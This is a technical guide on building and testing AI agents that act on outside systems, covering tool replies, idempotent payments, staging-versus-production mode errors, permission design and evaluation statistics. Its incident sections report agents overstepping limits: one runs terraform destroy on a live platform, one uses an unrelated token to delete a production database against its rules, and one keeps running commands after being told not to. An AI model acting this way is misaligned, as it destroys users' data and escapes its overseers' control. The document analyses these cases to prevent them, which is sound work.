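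A hidden false belief about an action can do damage even when the agent's final report is true. Suppose the taxi firm accepts a booking but its confirmation gets lost. The agent concludes that the booking failed, makes another, and tells the user that a taxi will take her mother to clinic B. That is correct, but two taxis will come. The agent may also save a note that the booking tool is unreliable and avoid it next week. A grader would catch the extra taxi by requiring exactly one booking, as Kadu and colleagues did.

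### What a tool should return

*Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator to test whether they would notice wrong results without an error message. SWE-agent, a coding agent from the same year, printed a message when a command succeeded without output, so that the model didn't have to interpret an empty response.

A more useful reply names the object that the action affected, gives its resulting state, and classes the outcome as success, failure or unknown. After a change of destination, it might read:

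```
CHANGE DESTINATION: SUCCEEDED
Booking:  T-4471
Stored:   taxi to clinic B, Thursday 09:30  (was clinic A)
Version:  6, from the booking database at 09:14:20
```

The "Stored" line has to come from the taxi firm's record after the change. If the tool copies it from the agent's request, it will read "clinic B" even when the firm's system has dropped the change, and it will mislead the agent more convincingly than a plain "OK". In Xu and colleagues' calendar experiment, the service accepted a request with an outdated field name and stored the meeting without participants. A reply that listed the stored meeting, with "Guests: none", would have put the failure in the agent's context.

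A database can often show what a write changed without another request. In PostgreSQL, adding a `RETURNING` clause to an update returns the changed rows. If no rows come back, the update changed nothing, and the tool should report that instead of an empty success. When an action covers many items, some may succeed and others fail, so the tool should also give counts, as in "Moved 0 of 14 files: destination folder does not exist."

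| Outcome | When the tool should report it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The outside system has stored the change | Continue |
| Failed | The outside system has confirmed that it did not make the change | Deal with the cause, then decide whether to retry |
| Unknown | No reply came, or the system has only queued the request | Find out before doing anything that depends on the result |

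Many tools can report only success or failure, so they report a missing reply as an error. An agent that reads "Error: request timed out" may reasonably conclude that nothing happened, and will miss the transition if the action did take effect.

### A payment that times out

Suppose the agent tries to pay the mother's $120 physiotherapy bill. The harness sends the payment and stops waiting after 30 seconds without a reply. The request may have been lost, the bank may have made the payment but its reply was lost, or the bank may still be processing it. The agent receives the same timeout message in each case, so it can't tell which one happened by reasoning alone. If it retries, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the bill may go unpaid.

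An idempotency key makes the retry safe. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, and the key is a unique label that lets the bank recognise repeated requests for one payment. It works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a random key, saves it, and sends it with the payment request.
2. If the bank has not seen the key, it makes the payment and stores the key with the receipt in a single database step.
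3. If the bank has already stored the key, it returns the original receipt and moves no money.

| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the bank | Pays once | Pays once |
| The bank paid, but its reply got lost | **Pays twice** | Returns the first receipt |
| The bank is still processing it | **May pay twice** | Waits, or replies that the payment is in progress |

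The bank must store the key and the payment together. If it made the payment first and recorded the key afterwards, a crash in between would leave a payment without a key, and the retry would pay again.

The harness should create the key, just as it should hold version numbers, because a model may copy the value wrongly or invent a new one. If each attempt had a new key, the bank would treat every attempt as a separate payment. With a tool split into "prepare" and "confirm" calls, the harness can create the key when the agent prepares the payment and attach it to every later confirmation of that draft. The harness should not build the key from the recipient and the amount, because an intended second payment of $120 next week would then look like a retry. The bank should also refuse a request that reuses a key with a different amount.

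Services usually delete old keys, so a retry long after the first attempt may pay again. A key also doesn't establish that the payment is still due. If the first request never reaches the bank and a relative then settles the bill before the retry, the key will be new to the bank and it will pay, unless the request is also conditional on the bill being unpaid.

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness can search recent payments for the invoice number. If the search doesn't show whether the payment went through, the agent should tell the user that the outcome is unknown. Some actions are idempotent without a key. Setting the taxi's destination to clinic B has the same result however many times the firm does it, whereas repeating an instruction to add a passenger adds another one each time. Without a version check, though, a retry could overwrite a change that somebody made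 to the destination between attempts.

### Reading back from the right place

When a tool's reply doesn't include the stored result, the agent or the harness can look it up after the action. Gupta blames the lost files on the lack of such a check after `mkdir`. But the lookup can also create a false belief, because many services save changes in a main database and answer lookups from copies that are updated slightly later.

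Say the agent changes the taxi's destination from clinic A to clinic B, and the main database stores the new record as version 6. Half a second later, the agent looks up the booking and reaches a copy that is two seconds behind. It reads "clinic A" and concludes that the change failed. If the action were a payment without an idempotency key, the agent might now pay a second time. The version number helps to interpret the result:

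| Version read | Destination read | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clinic A | The copy hasn't caught up, so read again |
| 6 | Clinic B | The system stored the change |
| 7 | Clinic A | Somebody changed the booking afterwards |

Without the version, the first and last rows are identical, and both look as if the system dropped the change. The harness should read from the main database where it can. Otherwise, it should keep reading until it gets version 6 or later, because the outcome is unknown until then.

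Reading back usually takes little time or money. The cost rule for checking a fact again applies here too, except that the chance that a reported success is false replaces the chance that the fact has changed. If a lookup costs five cents and a missed taxi costs $50, reading back is worthwhile when more than one in 1,000 success messages is false, provided the lookup reveals the failure in time to prevent the loss. Ordinary code can check whether a new folder exists within milliseconds and without calling the model, so there's little reason to skip that check.

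When a check runs matters more than how much work it adds. A check right after `mkdir` could have stopped the agent before it moved anything, whereas a check after the last move could only have reported the loss. Builders should place the check before the next action that relies on the result, especially if that action is hard to undo. For a large batch, the agent can also process one item and check it before processing the rest.

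### Stating the expected result first

Reading back tells the agent what the state is, but somebody still has to notice that it is wrong. The agent can make this easier by writing down the expected result before it acts. For the photos, it could have written:

```
Now:       883 photos to rename, about 250 other files
Expected:  883 photos with new names, all different; other files unchanged
```

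Ordinary code can then compare the expectation with the folder. A Cursor staff member also advised the user to have the agent print every rename command without running it, then check that the new names are unique. The list would have contained the same destination 883 times, and the user would have kept the photos. A setting that forbids overwriting would also have limited the damage, because the first rename would have succeeded and the other files would have stayed unchanged.

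It is best to have code compare the expected result with the actual one. *Seeing Isn't Believing* found that agents' expectations of their own actions outweighed observations that contradicted them, so a model that has just written "Expected: 883 photos" may read the result as a success. If code counts one file instead of 883, it can stop the task whatever the model concludes.

The expected result should come from the user's request, not the command. If the command contains the wrong booking number, an expectation copied from it will contain the same number, and the check will pass. This kind of comparison also can't detect a belief that was already out of date. At 9:11, the taxi agent would have expected a taxi to clinic A, read back a taxi to clinic A, and found no mismatch.

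## Keeping test and live systems, and planning and acting, apart

If an agent deletes the live database instead of a test copy, reporting the deletion accurately afterward does not undo it. In early 2026, coding agents deleted two live databases while apparently trying to remove something expendable.

### An old file changes what "destroy" means

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, described the earlier case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). On 26 February he was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and uses a state file to record what it manages. Grigorev already used Terraform for a platform that held two and a half years of students' work. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the platform, but he combined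 the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The deletion followed from several steps, most of them reasonable on their own:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that record, Terraform began creating infrastructure that already existed. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but it had already made some duplicates.
2. He asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those.
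3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.

That command deletes whatever the state file lists. With the newer file, it would have removed the duplicates. But the old file correctly listed the live platform, so the command removed the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The state file therefore worked as a mode, and the agent itself had changed that mode.

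Grigorev shared the false belief. He hadn't noticed the agent unpacking the folder, and its proposal to use `destroy` seemed logical to him. If the harness had required his approval at that moment, he would probably have given it.

About an hour earlier, Grigorev had caught a different mistake because he noticed that a list of resources was too long for the job. Terraform normally prints such a list before it destroys anything and waits for the user to type "yes", but he writes that the destructive command ran with automatic approval. Reviewing the list would have given him another chance to notice the error, if he could tell the live resources from their duplicates.

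### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations. Its founder, Jer Crane, announced in a post that the company's database had been deleted "yesterday afternoon". 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* dates the post to Saturday 25 April, so the deletion took place on Friday 24 April.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but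 it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the live volume and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. If so, it made a mode error, because it issued a command that would have done limited damage in staging but was disastrous in production. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) describes a more specific category, the "default error", in which a person assumes without checking that the usual conditions apply. Norman observed it at a photocopier, where people mainly checked the settings when they wanted something unusual. An agent that has worked in staging all afternoon could make the same kind of assumption.

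But the agent wrote its explanation afterwards, on request, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. A mode error also doesn't fully explain the deletion, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, in staging or elsewhere, and its project rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested them.

The other reading is that access and backups were at fault. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* attributes the failure to giving the agent production-level access. Crane blamed Railway for accepting the request without confirmation and for storing backups in the same volume as the data. He also wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputed this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), explaining that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment,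 but he conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion whatever the agent believed. But limiting a token to one environment restricts only where it works, not which commands it can run. Crane may have needed his token for the live site's domains, and a token limited to production could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

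Railway's own design could also mislead users, because a deletion through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the same deletion through its programming interface (API) took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to a customer who had lost a database on 13 April. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API could now also be undone for 48 hours.

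Both readings can be true, but the one about access is more useful to a builder because it identifies things someone can change before the next mistake and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own reasoning.

### Questions taken as permission

Disasters like these seem to be rare in ordinary coding sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, all from developers who had made their logs public. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these as unsupported by the log, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

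In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent went beyond what the developer had asked for. In one recurring pattern, a developer asked a question or requested an explanation, and the agent took this as permission to change the code. Tang and colleagues don't count this pattern separately from other kinds of overreach, such as adding infrastructure that nobody requested. Overreach of all kinds accounted for about one episode per 12 or 13 sessions.

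The study counts commands run against the wrong target as execution errors, together with malformed commands and wrong file paths. Execution errors account for 2.9% of episodes. Among those with a logged outcome, agents corrected about a fifth unprompted, compared with 3% for problems of all kinds. A malformed command usually produces an error message straight away, but a test that runs against the wrong database may finish normally, and a developer who doesn't notice has no reason to object. The study would miss that session, so the 2.9% figure is a poor measure of how often agents choose the wrong target.

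Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent had exceeded its explicit authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. When command-line agents damaged a system, they affected external systems in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents built into code editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents have a wider remit, which includes deployment. The agents and their work also differed between the two groups, so the interface itself may not be the cause.

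### Guessing the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how agents choose a target when the instructions are unclear. They built 69 kinds of task from the routine work of running software, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a test server. Each task came with 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in all, while the simulated system and the correct action stayed the same. The versions differed in three respects:

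- how clearly the user stated the intended action
- how exactly the user identified its target, from a full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects
- whether the instruction placed the work on a contained system or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread

The researchers tested five combinations of harness and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. All ran without asking for approval. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

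The agent did one or both of these in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination. Among the runs in which it took any action, the range was 56% to 68%.

| What changed in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Wrong target, when it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Target: exact name → vaguest phrase | 70.9% → 59.5% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Intended action: clearest → least clear | 72.3% → 58.5% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
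| Setting: contained → shared or production | 65.5% → 64.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Agents became slightly less willing to act as the target grew vaguer, but when they did act, they usually changed the wrong thing. Mentioning a production system made almost no difference. Giving the exact name of the target helped a great deal, but agents still exceeded the scope of the task in 31% of the runs where they had the name and acted.

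An agent could also stop and ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness, Codex, but in 11% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they did not test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode.

The models were smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, and the researchers deliberately made many instructions vague, so these rates don't predict how often accidents happen. The comparison between exact and vague targets is more informative, because only the wording changed.

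### Norman's rules applied to agents

In 1983 Donald Norman proposed three ways to prevent mode errors. Designers should avoid modes where they can, mark them clearly where they can't, and give different modes different commands, so that a command issued in the wrong mode does no harm. Lecture notes from MIT (2004) add that a mode can be temporary and end by itself. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* also includes Norman's advice to assume that people will make errors and to make the system insensitive to them.

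The three rules suggest different measures for an agent that may work on both test and live systems, and these measures would have affected the two incidents differently.

| Rule | Measure | Course platform | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the mode | Credentials that work only on the test system | Would have blocked the deletion | Would have blocked it if no other token was within reach |
| Mark the mode | A list of what the command will delete, labelled test or live | Might have alerted Grigorev | Doubtful, since the agent checked nothing |
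| Use different commands | Every deletion names its environment and target | Would probably have exposed the error | Would probably have exposed the error |

### Credentials that reach only one system

A company needs both a test system and a live one, but it can give an agent access to only one of them. An agent whose credentials work only in staging can't harm production through a mode error. Grigorev is now considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. With separate accounts, the old state file would still have listed the live platform, but AWS would have blocked the deletion.

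This protection fails if the agent can find other credentials. At PocketOS, the token was in a file unrelated to the task. The builder should keep live credentials off any machine where the agent can read files. The harness can hold them elsewhere and attach them only to approved calls, just as it holds version numbers for conditional writes.

Railway offers a connection of this kind for agents. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent then works with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that are never written to disk. An agent with a command line can still ignore the tools and send its own request with any token it finds, as happened at PocketOS, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent using this connection cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

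Separate credentials also don't help much if test and live systems share the same controls. In Ji and colleagues' study, agents exceeded the scope of the task in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic settings and 77% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 38% on any other kind of task. Unlike a branch or a file, a routing rule may serve several systems at once. An agent that edits a shared rule to fix staging can therefore change production without connecting to it.

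### Commands that name their target

The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb". Neither the agent nor a person reading the log could tell from it whether the volume was test or live. A deletion tool can require the environment and the full name as well, and compare both with its own records:

```
delete_volume(environment="staging", name="bookings-staging", id="3d2c42fb-...")

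REFUSED: this volume is "bookings-live" in environment "production".
Nothing was deleted.
```

The agent has to state in the command which mode it assumes, so that software can check it. The harness must not fill in these fields from the volume's record, because they would then always match. If the agent looks up the name itself, it will at least have the word "production" in its context before it issues the command.

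A builder could go a step further and give the tools different names, such as `delete_test_volume` for the test tool and `schedule_live_deletion` for the live one, and make each reject the other's volumes. A reviewer could then spot a mode error from the command alone, which isn't possible when "Delete all orders from March" looks the same in both modes. One question in the MIT notes is why anyone would have two modes that share no actions. The reason here is that the two databases have to behave alike, but the agent's commands for deleting them don't.

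None of these studies tested tool names. The closest evidence is from Ji and colleagues, who found that including the target's exact name in the user's request made agents much less likely to act on the wrong target. Users can do this without new software by writing "delete the branch `search-old`" instead of "delete the old one".

### What a label can and cannot do

A mode label has to reflect the system that will receive the command. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a panel light indicated that a relief valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. Norman explains that the light monitored the signal to close the valve, not the valve itself. A harness has the same flaw if it prints "STAGING" because a settings file contains that word while its token works on production. The harness should query the database or the hosting provider to find out which environment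 the connection reaches.

The label also has to be where the reader is already looking. The MIT notes cite the Caps Lock light as a label that fails, because a person who is typing has no reason to look at it. For an agent, the label should appear in the reply it reads just before it confirms an action.

Even a prominent, accurate label can only correct a false belief. The UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). A model that would knowingly take a harmful action isn't making a mode error, so only limits on its access would help.

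### Planning without the means to act

Many coding tools have a planning mode, in which the agent is supposed to read and propose but not change anything. If only an instruction in its context keeps the agent from acting, it can still make changes. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a bug in how the planning mode enforced its limits.

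A harness can enforce planning mode by giving the agent no way to change the real files or outside systems. It offers only read-only tools, runs any shell commands on a copy of the files without network access, and uses read-only credentials for outside systems. Blocking a list of dangerous commands is weaker, because there are many ways to delete a file from a shell. Without write access, an agent that mistakes a question such as "Could we drop the old bookings table?" for an order can't delete the table.

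The user's approval should then apply to one plan and not switch the agent into a general acting mode. Railway's dashboard lists proposed changes for the user to review before any take effect. Terraform can save a plan and later carry out exactly that plan, but it stops with an error if the state has changed in the meantime. With a saved plan to delete the duplicates, swapping in the old state file would have caused an error instead of a deletion.

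Grigorev chose a stricter arrangement in which Claude Code can no longer write files or run Terraform commands for him. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. This prevents the agent from destroying the platform the same way again, but he loses much of the time the agent saved. It also depends on him reading each plan closely, and `destroy` seemed logical to him last time.

### When the supervisor is wrong about the mode

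The person in charge can make a mode error too. Suppose a developer turns on automatic approval on Monday so that the agent can fix some spelling mistakes. On Tuesday she believes the agent is back to asking before each command, and she types, "The old bookings table looks unused, clear it out if so." This would be a sensible request if the agent asked first, because she could check the table's name before approving the command. With automatic approval still on, the agent may delete the live table before she sees the command.

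An experiment on text editing suggests how to make this less likely. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) asked 12 experienced and 12 new users of the editor vi to insert words into a document. In vi, the same keys either type text or move the cursor, depending on the mode. A second computer kept interrupting the participants with a small task. Participants switched modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal, and in half the conditions the whole screen turned dark pink while they were inserting text.

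Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect, explaining about 16% of the variation in errors compared with 5% for the screen colour. The pedal also shortened the pause before people resumed editing after an interruption, while the screen colour did not. Experts made slightly more errors than newcomers, though the difference could have been chance. In a follow-up experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressing worked better than one that locked in place. Sellen and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to lose track of a mode that they actively maintain.

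Nobody can hold down a pedal while an agent works for six hours, so the closest equivalent is a permission that expires, for example when the spelling task is finished or the developer closes the session. On Tuesday she would have to turn automatic approval on again, which would remind her of the mode. This is inferred from evidence about people editing text and needs to be tested with people supervising agents. Until then, expiry is still a sensible default, because having to answer a few extra prompts after forgetting to renew a permission is less harmful than losing a database, which can happen when someone forgets to withdraw one.

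Frequent prompts can become routine, as repeated warnings do. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, though most of those may well deserve approval. Norman's rule about different commands can help here too. Terraform asks for the word "yes" whether the user is deleting a test server or a company's entire infrastructure. If the harness asked for the name of the live database instead, a supervisor who believed that only duplicates would be deleted would have to type a name that contradicts that belief. Crane wants such confirmations to go through a separate channel, such as a text message, so that the agent can't supply the answer itself.

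### Leaving time to undo

Norman's advice to make systems insensitive to errors applies when all these measures fail. In both incidents, the command that removed the data also removed the customer's access to the backups. Grigorev and Crane got their data back because AWS and Railway still had copies that no longer appeared in their customers' consoles. AWS took 24 hours to restore Grigorev's database. PocketOS had to run for a time on a three-month-old backup.

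Neither man could have counted on this. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform, so that `terraform destroy` can't delete them. Every night an automatic process builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to check that the backup works. He has also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but he notes that a command can switch it off, so the agent's credentials should not include permission to do that.

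Railway's 48-hour period gives a customer enough time to notice a mistake when rental firms start calling the next morning, but it may be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter. A builder should set the period according to how long a loss could go unnoticed, and should prevent the agent from shortening it or emptying the bin.

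## Testing an agent by changing its surroundings mid-task

A version check or a state display may work well in a published experiment and badly with a particular company's tools. A builder can find out by changing a fact while the agent is working and seeing what it does. Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer paid $180 for a lamp that arrived broken, and the shop's policy record sets a limit on refunds, so the right amount is

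refund = min(price paid, limit when the refund takes effect).

The refund limit drops from $200 to $150 after the agent reads the policy but before it pays. An agent that relies on the old limit will refund $180, which is $30 over the new limit.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the rules.** Before the first run, the builder writes down the right refund, the number of runs, and what makes a run valid.
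2. **Deliver the old value.** The agent opens the policy page, and the harness records that the text with "$200" reached the model. The shop's server log can't establish this, because it shows only that the page left the server.
3. **Fire the change once.** When the agent next opens the refund form, the test software sets the limit to $150 and then switches itself off.
4. **Keep the task solvable.** The policy page stays available and now says $150, and the agent has enough actions left to read it again.
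5. **Score the committed record.** Software compares the payment in the shop's database with the limit at that moment. It also checks that there was only one payment, that nothing else changed, and that the agent's report matches the record.

The change should be triggered by something the agent does rather than by a timer. With a timer, a fast agent may pay before the change, and a slow one may not read the policy until after the change. Neither run would test how the agent handles an outdated belief.

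If the agent doesn't open the policy page, the change is never triggered, and the builder has to decide in advance how to count such a run. Kadu and colleagues counted untriggered runs as failures in their insurance experiment but replaced them in their clinic experiment. For refunds, counting them as failures seems right, since the agent paid without reading the policy, but the builder should report these runs separately from stale actions.

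If the model's provider has an outage during a run, the tester can replace that run. If the agent uses up its allowed actions, the run counts as a failure. Kadu and colleagues also capped replacements at two per condition and six per experiment. Without such rules, a tester could keep rerunning disappointing cases until one went well.

### Three controls

The builder runs the same refund in four versions, with the same instructions each time.

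| Version | What happens to the limit | Right refund | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | Falls from $200 to $150 | $150 | The agent relied on the old limit |
| No change | Stays at $200 | $180 | The agent can't do the task, or the test is broken |
| Harmless change | Falls from $200 to $190 | $180 | The agent or a version check overreacted |
| Unrelated change | Stays at $200, while the limit for furniture falls | $180 | The agent used the wrong record, or the change disrupted the page |

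Without a version of the task in which nothing changes, a wrong refund might only mean that the agent is bad at refunds. Kadu and colleagues changed the relevant record in all their main comparisons, so they could measure the effect of a display but not how much harm the change does. StaleWorld measures that harm by pairing stable worlds with changing ones.

The harmful version in the table can't distinguish a correct agent from one that simply copies the new limit, because both refund $150. The builder can tell them apart with a second set of tasks in which the limit rises from $120 to $200. The right refund in these tasks is $180. An agent using the old limit would refund $120, and one that copies the new limit would refund $200, so the builder can identify the mistake from the amount in the database.

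### A wrong decision or a late one

A refund can be wrong because the agent decided badly or because the limit fell while it was deciding. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate such cases by recording four times for each action:

- E, when the relevant fact changes
- O, when an observation reaches the agent's software
- D, when the software can no longer alter the action
- A, when the outside system receives the action, which for a refund is close to the commit

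Two runs can take equally long from O to A and fail for different reasons.

| Failure | In the refund example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A notice of the new limit appears and vanishes while the model is thinking | Observing during the model's reasoning |
| Stale | The new limit reaches the harness before D, but the payment uses the old one | Letting new information alter a pending action |
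| Invalidated | The amount is right at D, and the limit falls before A | A condition check at the commit |
| Late | The amount is right, but the payment arrives after the refund period has ended | A faster agent |

Chen and Wang then run the same task three ways. In the paused version, the task doesn't change while the agent thinks. In the replay version, the agent receives new observations when they would really arrive, but an action that was right for the first observation still counts. In the live version, the task keeps changing while the agent thinks, and the action has to be right when it arrives. An agent that fails in the paused version has made a bad decision, but one that fails only in the live version may have decided well on information that then went out of date.

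They tested agents that operate a screen, with 100 trials of each task. These are the results for three of the five tasks:

| Task | Paused | Replay | Live | Why the live runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a notification before it disappears | 100% | 100% | 0% | The click took 5.3 seconds, and the notification lasted 4 |
| Click a moving balloon | 100% | 100% | 0% | The click met the deadline but went to the balloon's old position |
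| Buy or sell according to a signal | 100% | 100% | 0% | The order met the deadline, but the signal had reversed |

Only the notification clicks were late. In the balloon task, Chen and Wang kept the timing the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the position of the click. At the higher speeds, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, and clicks based on the latest one always hit. (The perfect paused scores are partly a matter of selection, because an agent had to pass the paused version before entering the comparison.)

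Rerunning the model on a newer screenshot could cause more misses. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the original click hit every time, but rerunning the model added so much delay that every click missed. Rerunning worked in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed put, and in 98 of 100 when a login code changed once. A refund limit also usually changes once rather than continuously, so a refund agent that learns of a change has time to rerun the model.

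The tasks were small and built for the purpose, and Chen and Wang wrote a separate rule for updating a pending action in each one. The jump from 0% to 100% therefore shows how much fresh information helps under ideal conditions. But their three versions are easy to copy. For the refund, the builder can create the paused version by stopping the test shop's clock during model calls, and the replay version by accepting any amount that was right under the first limit.

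### When the test is at fault

A wrong refund can also result from a broken test. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page for a well-known test of customer-service agents, reports faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the test's 50 tasks. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects while developing their testing framework, EnvOS, including seven in code that had already scored model runs. An early version of the scoring code would have thrown out 25 genuine failures as faulty runs, making the agents look better than they were.

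EnvOS checks each task before any model attempts it. A script that follows the correct route has to succeed on every generated task, and scripts with a known weakness, such as never rereading the policy, have to fail. Other checks confirm that the mid-task change happens once, at the right request, and alters nothing else. The scoring code has to accept valid records and reject damaged ones. If a check can't run, the task doesn't pass. The model works from a separate account so that it can't read the answers.

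After each run, one program rechecks from the raw logs whether the run was valid, and another rechecks whether the outcome was right. In the clinic experiment, the first program agreed with the original verdict on all 53 attempts. This is limited evidence, because the same team wrote the programs, which all read the same logs.

Kadu and colleagues tested the checks themselves by running them on deliberately corrupted records. For example, a record might show the change happening before the agent saw the old value. The software should not count such a run.

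| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the cases | GPT-6, from the written rules and the file layout | A Gemini agent, from the rules, the layout and sample records |
| Who built them | Kadu and colleagues | The Gemini agent's own program |
| Corrupted records | 26 | 39 |
| Caught | 24 | 25 |
| No verdict | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted as clean | 0 | 12 |
| Valid records rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 |

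The second set is the harder test because the team did not help build the cases. The team disputes 19 of its 56 expected verdicts, some with good reason, since several corruptions altered only a stored result that the software recalculates anyway. Without the disputed cases, the software caught 25 of 29 corruptions and accepted two. But the team reviewed the cases after seeing the scores, and the software had accepted all ten of the corruptions they disputed. The software's true rate of false acceptances is probably higher than the first set suggests, with none, and lower than the second set suggests, with 12.

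In one record from a further set that Kadu and colleagues built themselves, the insurance database held the new limit while every policy page still displayed the old one. All five checking programs accepted the record. In the refund test, this fault would be especially unfair to an agent. The agent could reread the policy just before paying, see the old $200 limit and refund $180, and the tester would blame it for a stale belief. Testers can prevent this by comparing every page the agent receives after the change with the database.

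A small team doesn't need all of this at the start. A simple script of 143 lines caught 11 of the 12 clinic corruptions within its scope, the same number as the full software. A similar script for the insurance tasks caught only 6 of 12, while the full software caught 10. For refunds, a first script could check that the limit changed exactly once, that the agent had received the old limit before the change, that exactly one payment followed, and that its amount was right.

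### Four measures

A single success rate would not distinguish an agent that overpays from one that is too cautious to pay. The last column gives invented results for 20 refund tasks, each run once in every version.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale actions | Refunds that fit the old limit, out of all valid runs with a harmful change | 5 of 20 |
| Needless re-checks | Extra readings of the policy per run when nothing changes | 26 in 20 runs, or 1.3 each |
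| Harmless changes wrongly blocked | Runs with a harmless change that end without a refund | 3 of 20 |
| Recovery | Correct refunds, out of the harmful-change runs in which the agent received evidence of the change before the refund took effect | 12 of 14 |

An agent that refuses every refund takes no stale actions, but it also refuses refunds when the change in its surroundings is harmless. An agent that reads the policy before every step may take few stale actions but make many needless re-checks. These re-checks are needless only in hindsight, so they count as extra work rather than errors.

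The recovery rate counts only the runs in which the agent saw evidence of the change, such as the new policy page, a warning, or a refused payment, because an agent can't respond to a change it never heard about. In the example, the agent saw such evidence in 14 runs and got 12 of them right. If all five stale refunds came from the six runs without evidence, a better display would probably help more than a better model. If the builder also lets the agent reverse a wrong refund, those corrections belong in a separate count, because the customer has already seen the wrong amount.

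### How many runs are enough

To compare two designs, such as the refund form with and without the current limit on it, the builder can run the same tasks under both and use the calculation that Kadu and colleagues applied to the clinic display, a two-sided sign test. It ignores tasks with the same result under both designs. If all n of the others favour the same design,

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

Gemini improved on five of the insurance claims tasks, not quite enough to reach the 0.05 significance threshold. Reaching it takes at least six improvements, and more for each task that gets worse.

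| Tasks that got worse | Tasks that have to improve | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |

The test needs more than six tasks, because many will have the same result under both designs. If the new form fixes 30% of tasks and harms none, a test with 20 tasks has a 58% chance of producing at least six improvements. With 25 tasks, the chance is 81%. Running one task ten times can't replace running ten different tasks, since all ten runs could depend on the same quirk of that task.

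A different calculation applies when the agent makes no mistakes at all. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
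| 3,000 | 0.1% |

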